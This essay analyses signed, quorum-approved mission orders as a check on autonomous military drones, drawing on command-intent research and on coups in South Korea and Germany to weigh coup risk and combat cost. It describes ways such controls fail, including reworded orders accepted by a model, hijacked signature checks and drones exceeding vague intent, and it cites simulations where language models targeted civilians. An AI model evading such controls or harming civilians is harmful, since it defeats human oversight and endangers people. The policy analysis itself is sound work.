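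| Protect the government quarter this week. | The date, and whether it is inside the quarter if someone has drawn the boundary on a map. | What counts as a threat, whom to keep out or in, and how much force to use. |
| Restore order in the capital. | Whether it is inside the city limits, again given a map. | What order is, who is disturbing it, what it may do to them, and when the mission is over. |

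The observation order contains very little of H, though the drones could still film everyone who crosses the bridge on the way to a rally. "Restore order in the capital" contains nearly all of it, because the drones could clear the streets, occupy the television station and detain the opposition, with no end date.

The order about armoured vehicles is a less obvious case. It covers only one bridge, one afternoon and one kind of target, but it could still help a coup. If one began that afternoon, the vehicles on the bridge might be loyal tanks on their way to rescue the government, and the plotters would badly want them stopped. The narrow limits reduce the damage, because the permission ends at 18:00 and covers no other bridge, but they do not make the permitted act safe.

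The columns also show what a key holder is approving. The middle column is the same for everyone who reads the order, but the last column depends on software that the key holders probably did not write and may never have tested. The more of an order that falls in the last column, the less they know about what they have signed.

### How limits multiply

An order that covers 100 square kilometres for one day gives a force 100 square-kilometre-days in which to act. An order that covers 10,000 square kilometres for thirty days gives it 300,000, or 3,000 times as many. If the wider order also allows ten times as many machines, the factor rises to 30,000.

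Requests that sound modest have the same effect. The order at Harn lasts six hours and covers a circle of five kilometres around the bridge, about 79 square kilometres before the railway and the hospital district reduce it. If the brigade asked for another five kilometres and the rest of the day, the envelope would become about sixteen times as large, because doubling the radius quadruples the area and going from six hours to twenty-four quadruples the time. Likewise, if the key holders halve the area, the time, the number of drones and the munitions each one carries, the envelope shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size.

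This product measures how much room a force has, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the force is. An envelope of one square kilometre around parliament for one hour is tiny, but it is enough for a coup. Ten thousand square kilometres of empty sea for a month may contain almost nothing from H. The product is still useful as a warning. If a routine patrol suddenly needs an envelope 3,000 times the usual size, the key holders should ask why. Their signing devices could calculate the product and alert them to such jumps. They may need the alert, because people who face many requests a day will be tempted to sign wide orders to avoid further requests.

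### Why commanders leave intent vague

A human officer ordered to "restore order in the capital" would know without being told that the order does not cover arresting judges. In a chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006), a Canadian collection on command, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide intent into an explicit part, which the commander states, and an implicit part, which the commander leaves unstated to save time, assuming that subordinates understand it. They have compared intent to an iceberg, with the written order as the visible tip and a much larger body of personal, military and cultural expectations under the water.

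A commander could try to write down the unstated part of their intent. According to Pigeau and McCann, this would mean telling subordinates what not to do as well as what to do, which takes a very long time because there are far more unacceptable ways to carry out a mission than acceptable ones. The attempt would also fail in the situations where intent matters most. In *Unmanned Mission Command*, an article on the future command of naval drones, Tim McGeehan argues that modern operations are too complex and ambiguous for anyone to write complete instructions beforehand.

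Vague intent can work very well for human commanders. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his two carrier commanders, Fletcher and Spruance, a five-sentence letter on when to risk their ships. Shafley, in *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, summarizes it as avoiding attack unless you know you can win. Shafley, a U.S. Navy captain who commanded a destroyer squadron, admires the letter because most naval intent statements are, in his experience, full of jargon and hard to act on. Nimitz's letter constrained Fletcher and Spruance because they understood carrier warfare and knew what losing the carriers would mean for the rest of the campaign. The same instruction would be close to worthless as a limit on a machine, because a program can't check whether an admiral knows he can win, and some estimate of the odds would justify almost any attack.

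Pigeau and McCann list the conditions under which a commander can safely leave things unsaid. Subordinates must share the commander's knowledge of the mission and of the legal, professional and ethical rules that exclude most courses of action before planning starts. They must have similar reasoning ability, since knowing the rules does not by itself solve a new problem. They must also be committed to the mission, because people who are not can pretend not to understand and follow the letter of an order while ignoring its spirit.

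Even among people, a shared understanding of the commander's intent takes time to develop. Pigeau and McCann report a study by Peder Beausang, who asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders with coalition experience to graph how much effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most showed high effort for the first four to six months and a steep fall afterwards. Pigeau and McCann take this to mean that the commanders gradually became confident that subordinates understood them correctly. That interpretation is plausible, but it rests on the recollections of only 24 commanders.

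New drones have had no such months, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be. A developer could train a model on a great deal of military writing, and testers could watch how it behaves in exercises. Commitment is harder to establish. Pigeau and McCann's earlier article, *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), classed automated weapons under "dangerous command", meaning power held by someone who does not accept responsibility for it. They were thinking of much simpler systems, but the classification does not depend on how intelligent the machine is.

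McGeehan draws the opposite practical conclusion. He expects enemies to cut the links that let commanders supervise in detail, so he wants commanders to give all subordinates, "human and machine", the wide latitude of mission command. His argument is reasonable if the only aim is to win at sea. Such latitude also means a large A, and the key holders would have to accept whatever part of H came with it.

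### The Charge of the Light Brigade

In 1854, during the Crimean War, Field Marshal Lord Raglan watched from a ridge as Russian troops seized several artillery positions. He ordered his cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front" and stop the enemy from carrying away the guns. From the ridge it was clear which guns he meant. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) reports that the officers in the valley could see only one set of guns, a fortified Russian battery at the end of a mile of exposed ground. Lord Cardigan led about 670 men of the Light Brigade at it, and within twenty minutes 278 of them were dead or wounded.

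Getto, who writes on arms control, uses the Charge of the Light Brigade as a warning about AI in military command. He attributes the disaster to a single cause, that the people carrying out the order did not share the view of the person who gave it. That explanation is probably too simple for a historical event, but it closely fits the problem of the signed order. Raglan's order was genuine, and even if a digital signature had let the cavalry verify that it was authentic and unaltered, they could still have charged the wrong guns.

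If Raglan's order to the Light Brigade had included a field with the map position of the guns he meant, a machine in the valley would have found that the Russian battery was outside the authorized area and would not have attacked it. This is a strong historical argument for putting limits into fields that a program can compare with the world. The method helps less when the difficult word in an order is "threat" or "hostile", which can't be defined by a position on a map.

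### How well do subordinates infer intent?

Cardigan is a single, extreme case. Lawrence Shattuck, an American lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, published an experiment in 2000 that measured ordinary performance in four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. Their company commanders, four to a battalion, then had a week to write theirs.

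Shattuck's team then invented two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their assigned task, but they could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the companies completed their task easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond, and later compared this with what they proposed.

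This gave 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders found a match in 17, or 53%. Shattuck's team discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had reached the expected answer only by misreading the information. In the other three, the answers differed substantially, but the battalion commander thought his subordinate had the right general idea. That left 11 matches, or 34%. The officers had worked together for between one week and 21 months, and the longer relationships did not visibly produce better matches.

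Shattuck's results may overstate how often written intent fails among professionals from one army, which at first appears to be about half the time. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, points out in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) that Shattuck asked whether company commanders had chosen the battalion commander's own solution, not whether their solutions fell within the intent. A commander who wants a ridge defended may expect a subordinate to dig in on the forward slope, but be content if she digs in behind the crest. If the 17 matches all count as acts within the intent and nobody knows about the other 15, the true share within the intent could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

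Stewart connects the difference to national habits, suggesting that American officers tend to use intent to steer subordinates towards one solution, while British officers use it to mark a boundary. In one study he reviews, only eight of 35 American intent statements from exercises mentioned the higher-level goals that the mission served, and more than a third of the content described the plan. In another, a researcher asked 30 officers from each army whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. Over 80% of the British chose intent, compared with 40% of the Americans. Stewart admits that these studies used different methods and cannot settle the question. Officers also disagree about whether orders need a separate intent statement. In *Commander's Intent Redux*, a reply to a critic, the Canadian lieutenant-colonel Rolls argues that armies should drop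 it from the part of the order where it usually appears.

Stewart's objection is strong as a point about judging company commanders. It matters less to a key holder, who has to foresee what a force will do with an order before signing it. Shattuck's battalion commanders tried to predict how subordinates from their own units would respond to orders the battalion commanders had written themselves, and they were right in roughly half the cases or fewer. The sample was only sixteen company commanders in a garrison exercise, so the percentage could easily be different elsewhere. But a committee of key holders signing a vague order for machines would have less to go on than those battalion commanders had.

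Armies already give detailed orders to subordinates who lack a shared background. Stewart quotes a general with long experience of multinational command, who said that trying mission command on people who don't really understand it is likely to produce chaos, so coalitions end up using detailed orders. Drones share no more background with their commanders than an unfamiliar ally does, which suggests that they too should get detailed orders until there is good evidence that they can manage with less.

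### What tests of AI systems show

Governments are moving towards orders in plain language. In January 2026 the U.S. Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles by stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Constraints and timing could go into the checkable fields of a signed order, but desired effects and priorities mostly could not.

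In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Jovana Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models. Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, such an agent would probably break the goal into smaller ones, such as watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new radar track appeared, it would rearrange them without waiting for a person to rewrite the list. She argues that this ability to interpret and take initiative makes the agents attractive but also takes the decisions out of human hands. On her account, human judgment becomes ineffectual wherever such agents work in lethal operations, and she concludes that some of these uses cannot be justified for the foreseeable future. If such an agent were given a signed order, the key holders would approve a sentence and the agent would decide most of A afterwards.

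Whether machines interpret intent badly is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, state that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent, but they report no test. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) accepts that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but holds that it can build a working model of the objectives, the constraints and the commander's intent. The paper illustrates this with a scenario, not a test, in which an uncrewed ground vehicle handles an event nobody programmed it for by combining basic actions from a fixed list. The approach also needs someone to encode the commander's intent in a form the machine can use, and the encoding could easily leave out what the commander never stated.

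Testing is difficult because the tester needs to know what the commander meant. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a study of spacecraft manoeuvres, uses a language model to turn an operator's command into a structured mission. It generates its test commands, in three sets of 100, by applying templates to structured missions written beforehand, so each command has a correct answer to score against. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model can recover a meaning that somebody has already fixed, but commander's intent is for situations where nobody has fixed the meaning, and those may have no single correct answer.

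In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial language models on the background knowledge that Pigeau and McCann say a subordinate needs. They used 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the U.S. military's ethics regulation, and found what they call critical gaps. A model that does badly on such questions lacks the knowledge that is supposed to rule out the worst readings of an order, and even one that does well might misjudge what a commander wants. The machine's own dispositions settle whatever the order leaves open, and these differ from model to model. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three language models, now superseded, through 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

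### Permitted steps, forbidden result

So far A has contained only single acts. Some members of H are combinations of acts, which is why Oktenli objected to checking each act separately.

Suppose six bridges lead into the government quarter, and an order allows drones to close any of them during a riot. Closing one bridge is ordinary traffic control. But in one of the 64 possible combinations of open and closed bridges, all six are closed and the quarter is under siege, even though every drone has followed the order.

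The key holders can prevent this by choosing the combination in advance, as they do when they replace a cap of 200 machines with a list of 200 serial numbers. They could name four of the six bridges and let the drones close only those. The commander can then no longer choose which four to close when the riot moves. Someone must also notice beforehand that the bridges matter together, and nobody can do that for every combination in a large city.

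Amendments also give a commander a way to avoid the quorum. In the earlier example, moving the drones 500 metres along the river took one signature, while crossing the railway took three. A commander with one compliant key holder could request 500 metres twenty times and move the force ten kilometres without asking the other four. The remedy is to measure each change from the last order that a full quorum approved. A second 500-metre request would then count as a move of one kilometre, and at a set distance the other key holders would have to sign.

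Separate orders can add up in the same way. On Monday the key holders approve drones to watch the television station, on Tuesday others to guard the airport, and on Wednesday a third group to stop armoured vehicles on the bridges. Each order has a respectable reason, but by Wednesday night one general holds the television station, the airport and the roads into the city. If each request went to a different three of the five key holders, perhaps only one of them saw all three. A panel would need a list of every order in force, and would have to consider what the orders together would let the commander do. The drones could not do this check, since each has access only to its own order.

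### What control measures can and cannot exclude

Defenders of signed orders can reply that the control measures are meant to constrain the machine, not the statement of intent, and that the key holders can make those measures as tight as they like. Pigeau and McCann's 2002 article supports the general idea. In their account, structures and procedures such as rules of engagement reduce an endless range of possible actions to a manageable one. The defenders are right about where the constraint lies, but their reply holds for some harms and not for others.

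| Harmful act | Can limits on place, time, number and target type exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Drones approved for the front attack the capital, 200 kilometres away. | Yes, by place. |
| Drones keep patrolling the streets after the emergency ends. | Yes, by time. |
| A small guard force grows into an army. | Yes, by listing the machines. |
| Drones shoot demonstrators. | Yes, if the order allows no attacks on people. If it allows attacks on armed people, the software has to decide who is armed. |
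| Drones destroy a tank with a crowd around it. | Only in part. The order can rule out a hospital district, but not a crowd that might gather anywhere. |
| Drones shoot soldiers who are surrendering. | No. The soldiers are the same target in the same place as a minute earlier. |
| Drones on the approach roads stop loyal troops from reaching the government. | No. Loyal and rebel units may drive the same tanks. |
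| Drones posted to protect parliament keep its members from leaving. | No. A guard and a jailer stand in the same place. |

The limits exclude acts that are wrong because of where or when they happen, their scale, or the kind of object they target, but not acts that are wrong because of who the people are, what they are doing at that moment, or why the force is there. An order could and should add a field for any of these, such as "no attack on anyone surrendering". But the drone would then have to recognize a surrender, so the field would belong in the last column of the earlier table, with the things a machine has to interpret.

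The most reliable exclusion is to withhold weapons. If an order allows the drones to fly and observe but never to attack, then every shooting lies outside A, however badly the software judges people. An army might use a middle setting, under which drones fire only when fired upon (air-defence units already have graded settings, called weapons control statuses), but a drone then has to decide whether a sound it detected was a shot. Some of H remains inside A even if the drones are unarmed, because they can still follow opposition leaders home or hover outside a parliament while its members vote.

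Pigeau and McCann stress that tight limits also have a disadvantage, because any fixed procedure excludes options that might have suited the problem better. They compare this to a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what their contracts require, and production slows or stops because the rules don't cover the many small problems that willing workers solve every day. A drone force that acts only within tight limits always has this problem. At Harn, it would see the enemy's reserve cross a ford one kilometre outside its circle but could not act.

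The reply is therefore strongest for a force fighting on a frontier, where the targets are mostly military vehicles and the order can mark out an area on a map that is far from the capital. The problem is much harder for a government that uses armed drones for internal security. Its drones have lawful work in the same streets, on the same days and around the same buildings that a coup would need, so an order that allows this work also puts them where plotters would want them.

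## Would signed mission orders stop a coup?

Coup plotters need an armed force to act for them, and a state can guard against that in two ways. It can rely on latitude, leaving enough people between an order and its execution that some may question, delay or refuse it. Or it can use a lock, such as a drone's signature check, that keeps the force from moving until the required key holders approve. The lock fails if a few key holders go along with the plot, whereas latitude fails if most of the people in the chain do.

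An officer who obstructs a coup isn't showing disciplined initiative in the U.S. Army's sense, because he is working against his superior's intent. But like the battalion commander at Harn, he can act only because a person on the spot has to decide what to do with an order.

Davidson and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons that obey one person would remove the need to convince soldiers to take part in a coup. They argue that mature democracies rarely see military coups today because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A head of state could obtain such weapons without announcing a plot, by insisting during a crisis that they obey the commander-in-chief. In one of the paper's scenarios, the makers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. The head of state would not need to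 automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

The argument assumes machines that can fully replace soldiers, which Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 would take far more capable AI than existed then. It also depends on soldiers' refusal being a real obstacle to coups, and the record is mixed. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which human soldiers carried out.

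### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long conflict with the opposition that controlled the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so he had to keep its members from voting. They voted to demand this at 01:02, two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, and anyone who slowed the troops before then helped them do it.

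Several South Korean officers resisted orders during the martial law attempt of December 2024, according to Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. The special forces' helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did. A lieutenant colonel ordered to drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd did little to comply. The soldiers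 at the Assembly broke windows and furniture but fired no shots.

The best-known refusal is now in dispute. Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial* reports that Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded a security group in the Capital Defense Command, testified that his superior, Lee Jin-woo, had ordered him to support the special forces in dragging lawmakers out. Won credits him with stopping his troops short of Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. One special prosecutor judged his conduct passive or a refusal and did not charge him, but a second special prosecution team charged him in August 2026. The second team alleges that he sent units towards the Assembly with batons and did not promptly withdraw them after Lee told him to remove lawmakers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.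 Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports evidence that he told the units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take their batons. His lawyers say that he took the deployment for an unannounced drill and held the troops back on purpose.

Both accounts could describe an officer who obeyed only in part. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, also obeyed only in part, sending officers to block the Assembly but not carrying out the order to arrest its members. Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* reports that the court removed him from office in December 2025 for carrying out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful.

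The Court had removed Yoon himself on 4 April 2025, by a unanimous vote of eight justices. *SPECIAL NOTE* translates into English the verdict that the acting chief justice read out. The Court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. The commander had testified to this (The Korea Times, 2025), while the former defence minister denied it. The Court said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because of the resistance of citizens and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police", but that this did not make Yoon's violations any less grave.

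The justices had heard 16 witnesses, so their view carries weight, though they did not try to measure how much each cause contributed. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) likewise lists the troops' hesitation among several causes, with the citizens outside, the opposition members who climbed the walls, and support from both sides of the Assembly. Nobody can know whether the vote would have taken place if the helicopters had landed at 23:00. The evidence does show that latitude caused a delay, which other people used.

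Suppose the soldiers had been drones that obeyed any order with three of five signatures, and the keys were held by the president, the defence minister, and the heads of the special forces, the Capital Defense Command and military counterintelligence, a natural choice for missions in the capital. According to the Court's findings and the officers' accounts, Yoon gave the orders, the minister passed them on and asked for the whereabouts of 14 people he might arrest, Lee told Cho to remove lawmakers, and the counterintelligence chief ordered the seizure of the servers. Those four would probably have signed, so the special forces commander's signature would not have been needed. With a suitably worded order, the drones would have flown to the Assembly. The colonels and legal officers would have held no keys, and drones cannot do their duty passively, as soldiers can.

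A better-designed lock might have stopped them, and South Korea already had two rough models of one. The first was Colonel Kim's approval, which worked because he insisted on knowing the purpose of the flight and the helicopter crews waited for his answer. The second was the law on martial law, which requires the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers. The Court found that Yoon never obtained them, but soldiers moved anyway, since a sergeant can't tell whether the prime minister has signed a decree. A drone could be programmed to require the prime minister's digital signature for any mission against targets at home. It is unknown whether he would have signed. Yoon had briefly explained the purpose of martial law to him and nine ministers just before announcing it.

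Davidson and colleagues' other proposal, in which junior officers each command a small group of machines, would preserve more of what happened that night. If ten officers each controlled 20 drones, a general would have to persuade all ten to move the full 200, but each refusal would ground only 20. Three refusals would leave him 140 drones, which might be plenty, whereas three refusals on a panel of five would leave him none.

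### Germany, July 1944

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb and then seize the state using Valkyrie, an existing army plan. The plan was to use the Reserve Army, the troops stationed at home, against unrest such as a revolt by forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht, Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg turned it into the outline of a coup. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander 2019) explains that the commanders of the military districts had to report the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units every Friday. These routine reports gave the plotters current figures on the troops they meant to use, from people who did not know what the figures were for.

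Apart from Hitler, only the commander of the Reserve Army, General Friedrich Fromm, could start the plan. Fromm learned by telephone that Hitler had survived the bomb, and he refused. Olbricht had the orders sent anyway, and the conspirators took Fromm prisoner. In the first message, published in English as *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944), they announced that Hitler was dead. They also claimed that the government had declared martial law and transferred executive power to the commander-in-chief of the armed forces. The message bore the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, who did not hold that post. He had been in the officers' reserve before the coup, and the plotters hoped his name would still carry enough authority.

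The plotters' orders partly worked for several hours. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* describes units marching on Berlin's government quarter on the orders of the city's commandant. In Paris the plotters put the Gestapo and the SS out of action for several hours, and Vienna, Prague and Kassel followed some of the orders. But the conspirators did not send the orders until about 16:00, more than three hours after the explosion, and most district headquarters received them late, together with contrary orders from Hitler's headquarters. In Berlin, officers loyal to the Nazi party became suspicious. Major Otto Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the ministries, spoke to Hitler by telephone at about 19:00 and turned his men against the plot. The radio reported that Hitler was alive, but Stauffenberg kept telling the districts until 21:05 that he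 was dead. Shortly before midnight Fromm, free again, ordered the execution of the leading conspirators.

Few of the commanders who stopped obeying seem to have asked whether the orders were lawful. They obeyed while they thought the orders came from the rightful authority, and changed sides when they learned who that was. Jander thinks the conspirators relied too much on the formula "Orders = Obedience", but he also regards Hitler's survival as decisive. Hitler's death would have released soldiers from their personal oath to him and brought undecided generals into the plot. Valkyrie is therefore evidence that soldiers can act on news that contradicts their orders, but only weak evidence that their consciences stop coups.

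Drones that needed Fromm's digital signature would not have moved at 16:00, because Olbricht could put another man's name on a teleprinter message but could not have forged that signature. The requirement would have given little protection if Fromm had been the only key holder, since the plotters were holding him under guard and Stauffenberg was his chief of staff. It would have been much harder to capture five key holders in five cities in an afternoon.

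If the plotters had collected enough signatures, though, the drones would have been far more useful to them than Remer's battalion. Neither a telephone call from Hitler nor a radio broadcast would have stopped the drones. They would have carried on until the order expired or enough key holders signed a cancellation, and some of those key holders might have been locked up with Fromm. Requiring signatures makes false authority harder to obtain, but it also removes the chance for soldiers to have second thoughts, which helped defeat the plot in 1944.

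Valkyrie also shows the danger of approving plans in advance. Hitler had approved the original plan, and the conspirators needed only to change it and activate it. An army might want its key holders to sign contingency plans in peacetime so that a single commander could activate them in an emergency. A plotter could then use a plan that was already signed, so each activation and each amendment would need its own quorum of key holders.

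Signed orders protect whoever controls the keys. A signing system that stopped Olbricht would also have protected Hitler, and people living under a dictatorship would be better off if the army didn't have one. The case for signed orders is strongest in a state whose leaders already answer to courts and elections.

### Plotters who don't need a quorum

A general who acts without his government should find a lock very hard to beat if he has only machines. If the army still has human units, he can use those. Suppose he sends 1,000 soldiers to occupy parliament and detain three of the five key holders. The other two can't form a quorum, so the loyal drones stay on the ground while he consolidates power. Remer, by contrast, needed only one telephone call to change sides. Since a few battalions can carry out a coup when nobody intervenes, a lock that grounds the rest of the army may help the plotters.

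If deputies could take over the keys of anyone who went missing, plotters would have an incentive to make key holders disappear until a friendly deputy took over. It is probably safer to scatter the key holders, keep their names and locations secret, and leave some human units near the capital outside the system.

An attacker who relies on stolen keys must steal as many as the threshold requires, which is much harder than forging one field marshal's name. But Davidson and colleagues describe an attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else, who disables some of an army's autonomous systems and seizes the rest. They expect such systems to share flaws if AI from a single project designs most of them in a hurry. An attacker who can replace the program that checks signatures doesn't need the keys, and could use the same flaw to take over every drone of that model on the same night.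 The Valkyrie plotters had to deceive each headquarters separately. Signed orders also wouldn't stop plotters from using drones they build themselves, which is another route to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Who holds the keys, and who appoints them

The three-of-five rule looked strong earlier because each key holder had only a 10% chance of being corrupt. If one person chooses all five for their loyalty to him, and each has a 90% chance of being loyal, at least three will approve his illegal order 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single appointee. Requiring three of five is safer than relying on one key holder only if each is less than 50% likely to go along, and above 50% it increases the risk.

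South Korean prosecutors allege an attempt to select people this way. A special prosecutor alleges that the counterintelligence chief had officials screen generals between March and September 2024, on the assumption that the heads of the special forces, the Capital Defense Command and his own command would stay in their posts (Financial News, 2026). He is also accused of keeping generals who opposed martial law from promotion. In the imagined panel above, the holders of the same three posts received the military keys.

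The power to replace key holders is as dangerous as the power to appoint them. If a key belongs to an office and the president can dismiss the officeholder, he can keep replacing people until he finds one who will sign. Parliament could give key holders fixed terms, or make a new key valid only after 30 days unless the existing holders approve it sooner. Davidson and colleagues concede that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but reply that removing them would be difficult and that many usurpers may be opportunists who seize power only if it happens to be within reach.

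Key holders from other branches of government change the arithmetic only if the president's appointees can't reach the threshold alone.

| Who appoints the five key holders | Signatures needed | Can the president's appointees approve an order alone? | Can the others approve one without them? | Can the others block a lawful order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President 5 | 3 | Yes | There are no others | No |
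| President 3, legislature 1, courts 1 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| President 3, legislature 1, courts 1 | 4 | No, they need one more | No | Yes, if both refuse |
| President 2, legislature 2, courts 1 | 3 | No, they need one more | Yes, if all three agree | Yes, if all three refuse |

If a panel consists of a judge, a legislator and three presidential appointees, and an order needs only three signatures, the appointees can authorize it without the other two. Requiring four signatures would fix this, but absences would then stall more orders. Any arrangement that prevents the president from acting alone also lets the others stop him from acting if they all refuse.

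Under the four-signature rule, Yoon would have needed the legislator's or the judge's signature. If the legislator had been the Assembly's speaker, he would have had no reason to approve a mission to empty his own chamber. But the speaker was also among the 14 people the defence minister wanted to locate. Plotters would target independent key holders first, and someone under arrest can be forced to sign, so the key holders would need guards who do not take orders from the president.

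A legislature may also use its key to bargain in ordinary politics, since the key lets it stop deployments. By the time Yoon declared martial law, the Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions against members of his government and other officials, and the Court noted concerns that it was using them as political pressure. One compromise is to require the legislature's signature only for missions inside the country, where a coup would take place, and to leave distant fronts to the military. This would not work during an invasion, when the front is inside the country.

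Independent key holders also can't do their job if nobody appoints them. South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine seats and needs six votes to remove a president, but only eight justices were sitting when it ruled on Yoon (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had failed to appoint three justices chosen by the Assembly, which four justices later called unconstitutional (JURIST, *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president*, 2025). Han's successor as acting president withheld the ninth appointment. The Court ruled on 27 February that he had no right to do so (International IDEA, *Republic of Korea*, 2025), but the seat was still empty at the verdict in April. If all three seats had stayed empty, one dissenting vote would have kept Yoon in office.

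The same problem could defeat the court veto that Davidson and colleagues suggest. If drones may fly unless a judge objects, a president could remove the veto by leaving the judge's post vacant. Requiring a judge's signature before drones fly is safer against a coup, because a vacancy would ground them and give the president a reason to fill the post. However, it also leaves the army dependent on one more appointment.

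### Should machines be able to refuse?

Signed orders can't help when the people who hold the signing keys approve a crime. Davidson and colleagues therefore want autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders, sometimes even when a military leader insists that they are legal. They acknowledge that this would be a large change. Military AI systems today follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for the legality of the systems' actions.

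One objection to machines that can refuse illegal orders is that they will sometimes refuse legal ones, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The law is often unclear in a crisis. According to Asia Business Daily, the South Korean police chief's lawyers argued that someone without legal training could not have judged clearly within the three hours that martial law lasted, when the Constitutional Court itself had needed three months. The Court did not accept this excuse, and two military legal directors had objected without waiting for a court. But those directors were lawyers who knew their units and the country's politics, and a drone with a model of the law may lack that knowledge.

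Even a very accurate model would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one order in 10,000 serves a coup, and the model refuses 99% of such orders but also 1% of lawful ones. In 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and, most likely, the one that serves the coup. Officers would soon demand a way to override the model, and a plotter would use the same override.

The best reply is to let machines refuse very few orders. Davidson and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. A machine applying that rule has to recognize where it is and whether its target is a foreign soldier, which is still difficult but much narrower than deciding whether martial law is constitutional. If such cases came up 50 times a year, the same 1% error rate would produce one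 mistaken refusal every two years, and the army could send soldiers instead. This works only if the army keeps enough soldiers, and the rule wouldn't stop drones from blocking a door without firing.

A machine that refuses an order could also return it to the key holders with the reason for the refusal, so that honest ones could reconsider. This would not stop a quorum of dishonest key holders, so for a short list of acts, such as attacking a parliament, no signature should be able to override the refusal.

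Even so, machine refusal would be a poor substitute for human refusal. Soldiers differ, so a plotter can't be sure in advance which of them will refuse. Machines that run the same model will tend to respond in the same way, and a plotter with access to a copy can reword an order until the model accepts it. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several independent developers, which would restore some of the variety. In December 2024 the 1st Corps stayed in its barracks while other corps sent troops. If every corps had relied on copies of one model, they would probably all have acted the same way.

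## What would mission checkpoints cost in combat?

Many armies will never face a coup, but a mission checkpoint would apply to every autonomous mission they launched in a war. The burden would depend largely on when approval took place. Drones can check an order signed before launch without a radio link, but changing the order in flight requires new signatures, which must get through the enemy's jamming.

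### Delay and missed targets

Approval before launch often causes no delay, because the key holders can read the order while crews charge batteries, load munitions and plan routes. If the preparation takes an hour and the reading takes ten minutes, the drones leave when they would have left anyway.

The delay matters when the drones are ready and the target is moving. Suppose scouts see an enemy column leaving the bridge at Harn at 30 kilometres an hour, and three key holders each need ten minutes to read the order. If they read it at the same time, the column will be five kilometres away when they finish, at the edge of the area the drones may enter. If they read it one after another, the column will be 15 kilometres away.

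An army would lose some targets while waiting for authorization. If targets stay within reach for up to an hour, with every duration equally likely, a ten-minute delay loses one in six of them and a thirty-minute delay loses half. Delays would also grow when they did the most harm, because an enemy offensive hits many units on the same morning. If ten battalions send requests to one panel at once and the panel reviews them one at a time, taking ten minutes each, the last battalion waits 100 minutes for an answer.

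A commander can avoid all this by asking for the order before there is a target and keeping drones in the air under that order. But the order then has to cover every place where a target might appear, so it will be broader than one written for a column that scouts have already seen.

### The load on approvers

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in action, and each order covers 20 drones for a two-hour mission. The army would need 25 orders an hour. If three key holders each spend ten minutes reading every order, the reading takes 12.5 person-hours every hour, or 300 a day. A single panel of five could not do it, since each member would have to read for 60 hours a day.

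Now suppose each order covers 100 drones for 24 hours. The army needs ten orders a day, and each of the five key holders spends an hour reading them. That takes five person-hours a day, one-sixtieth of the previous load.

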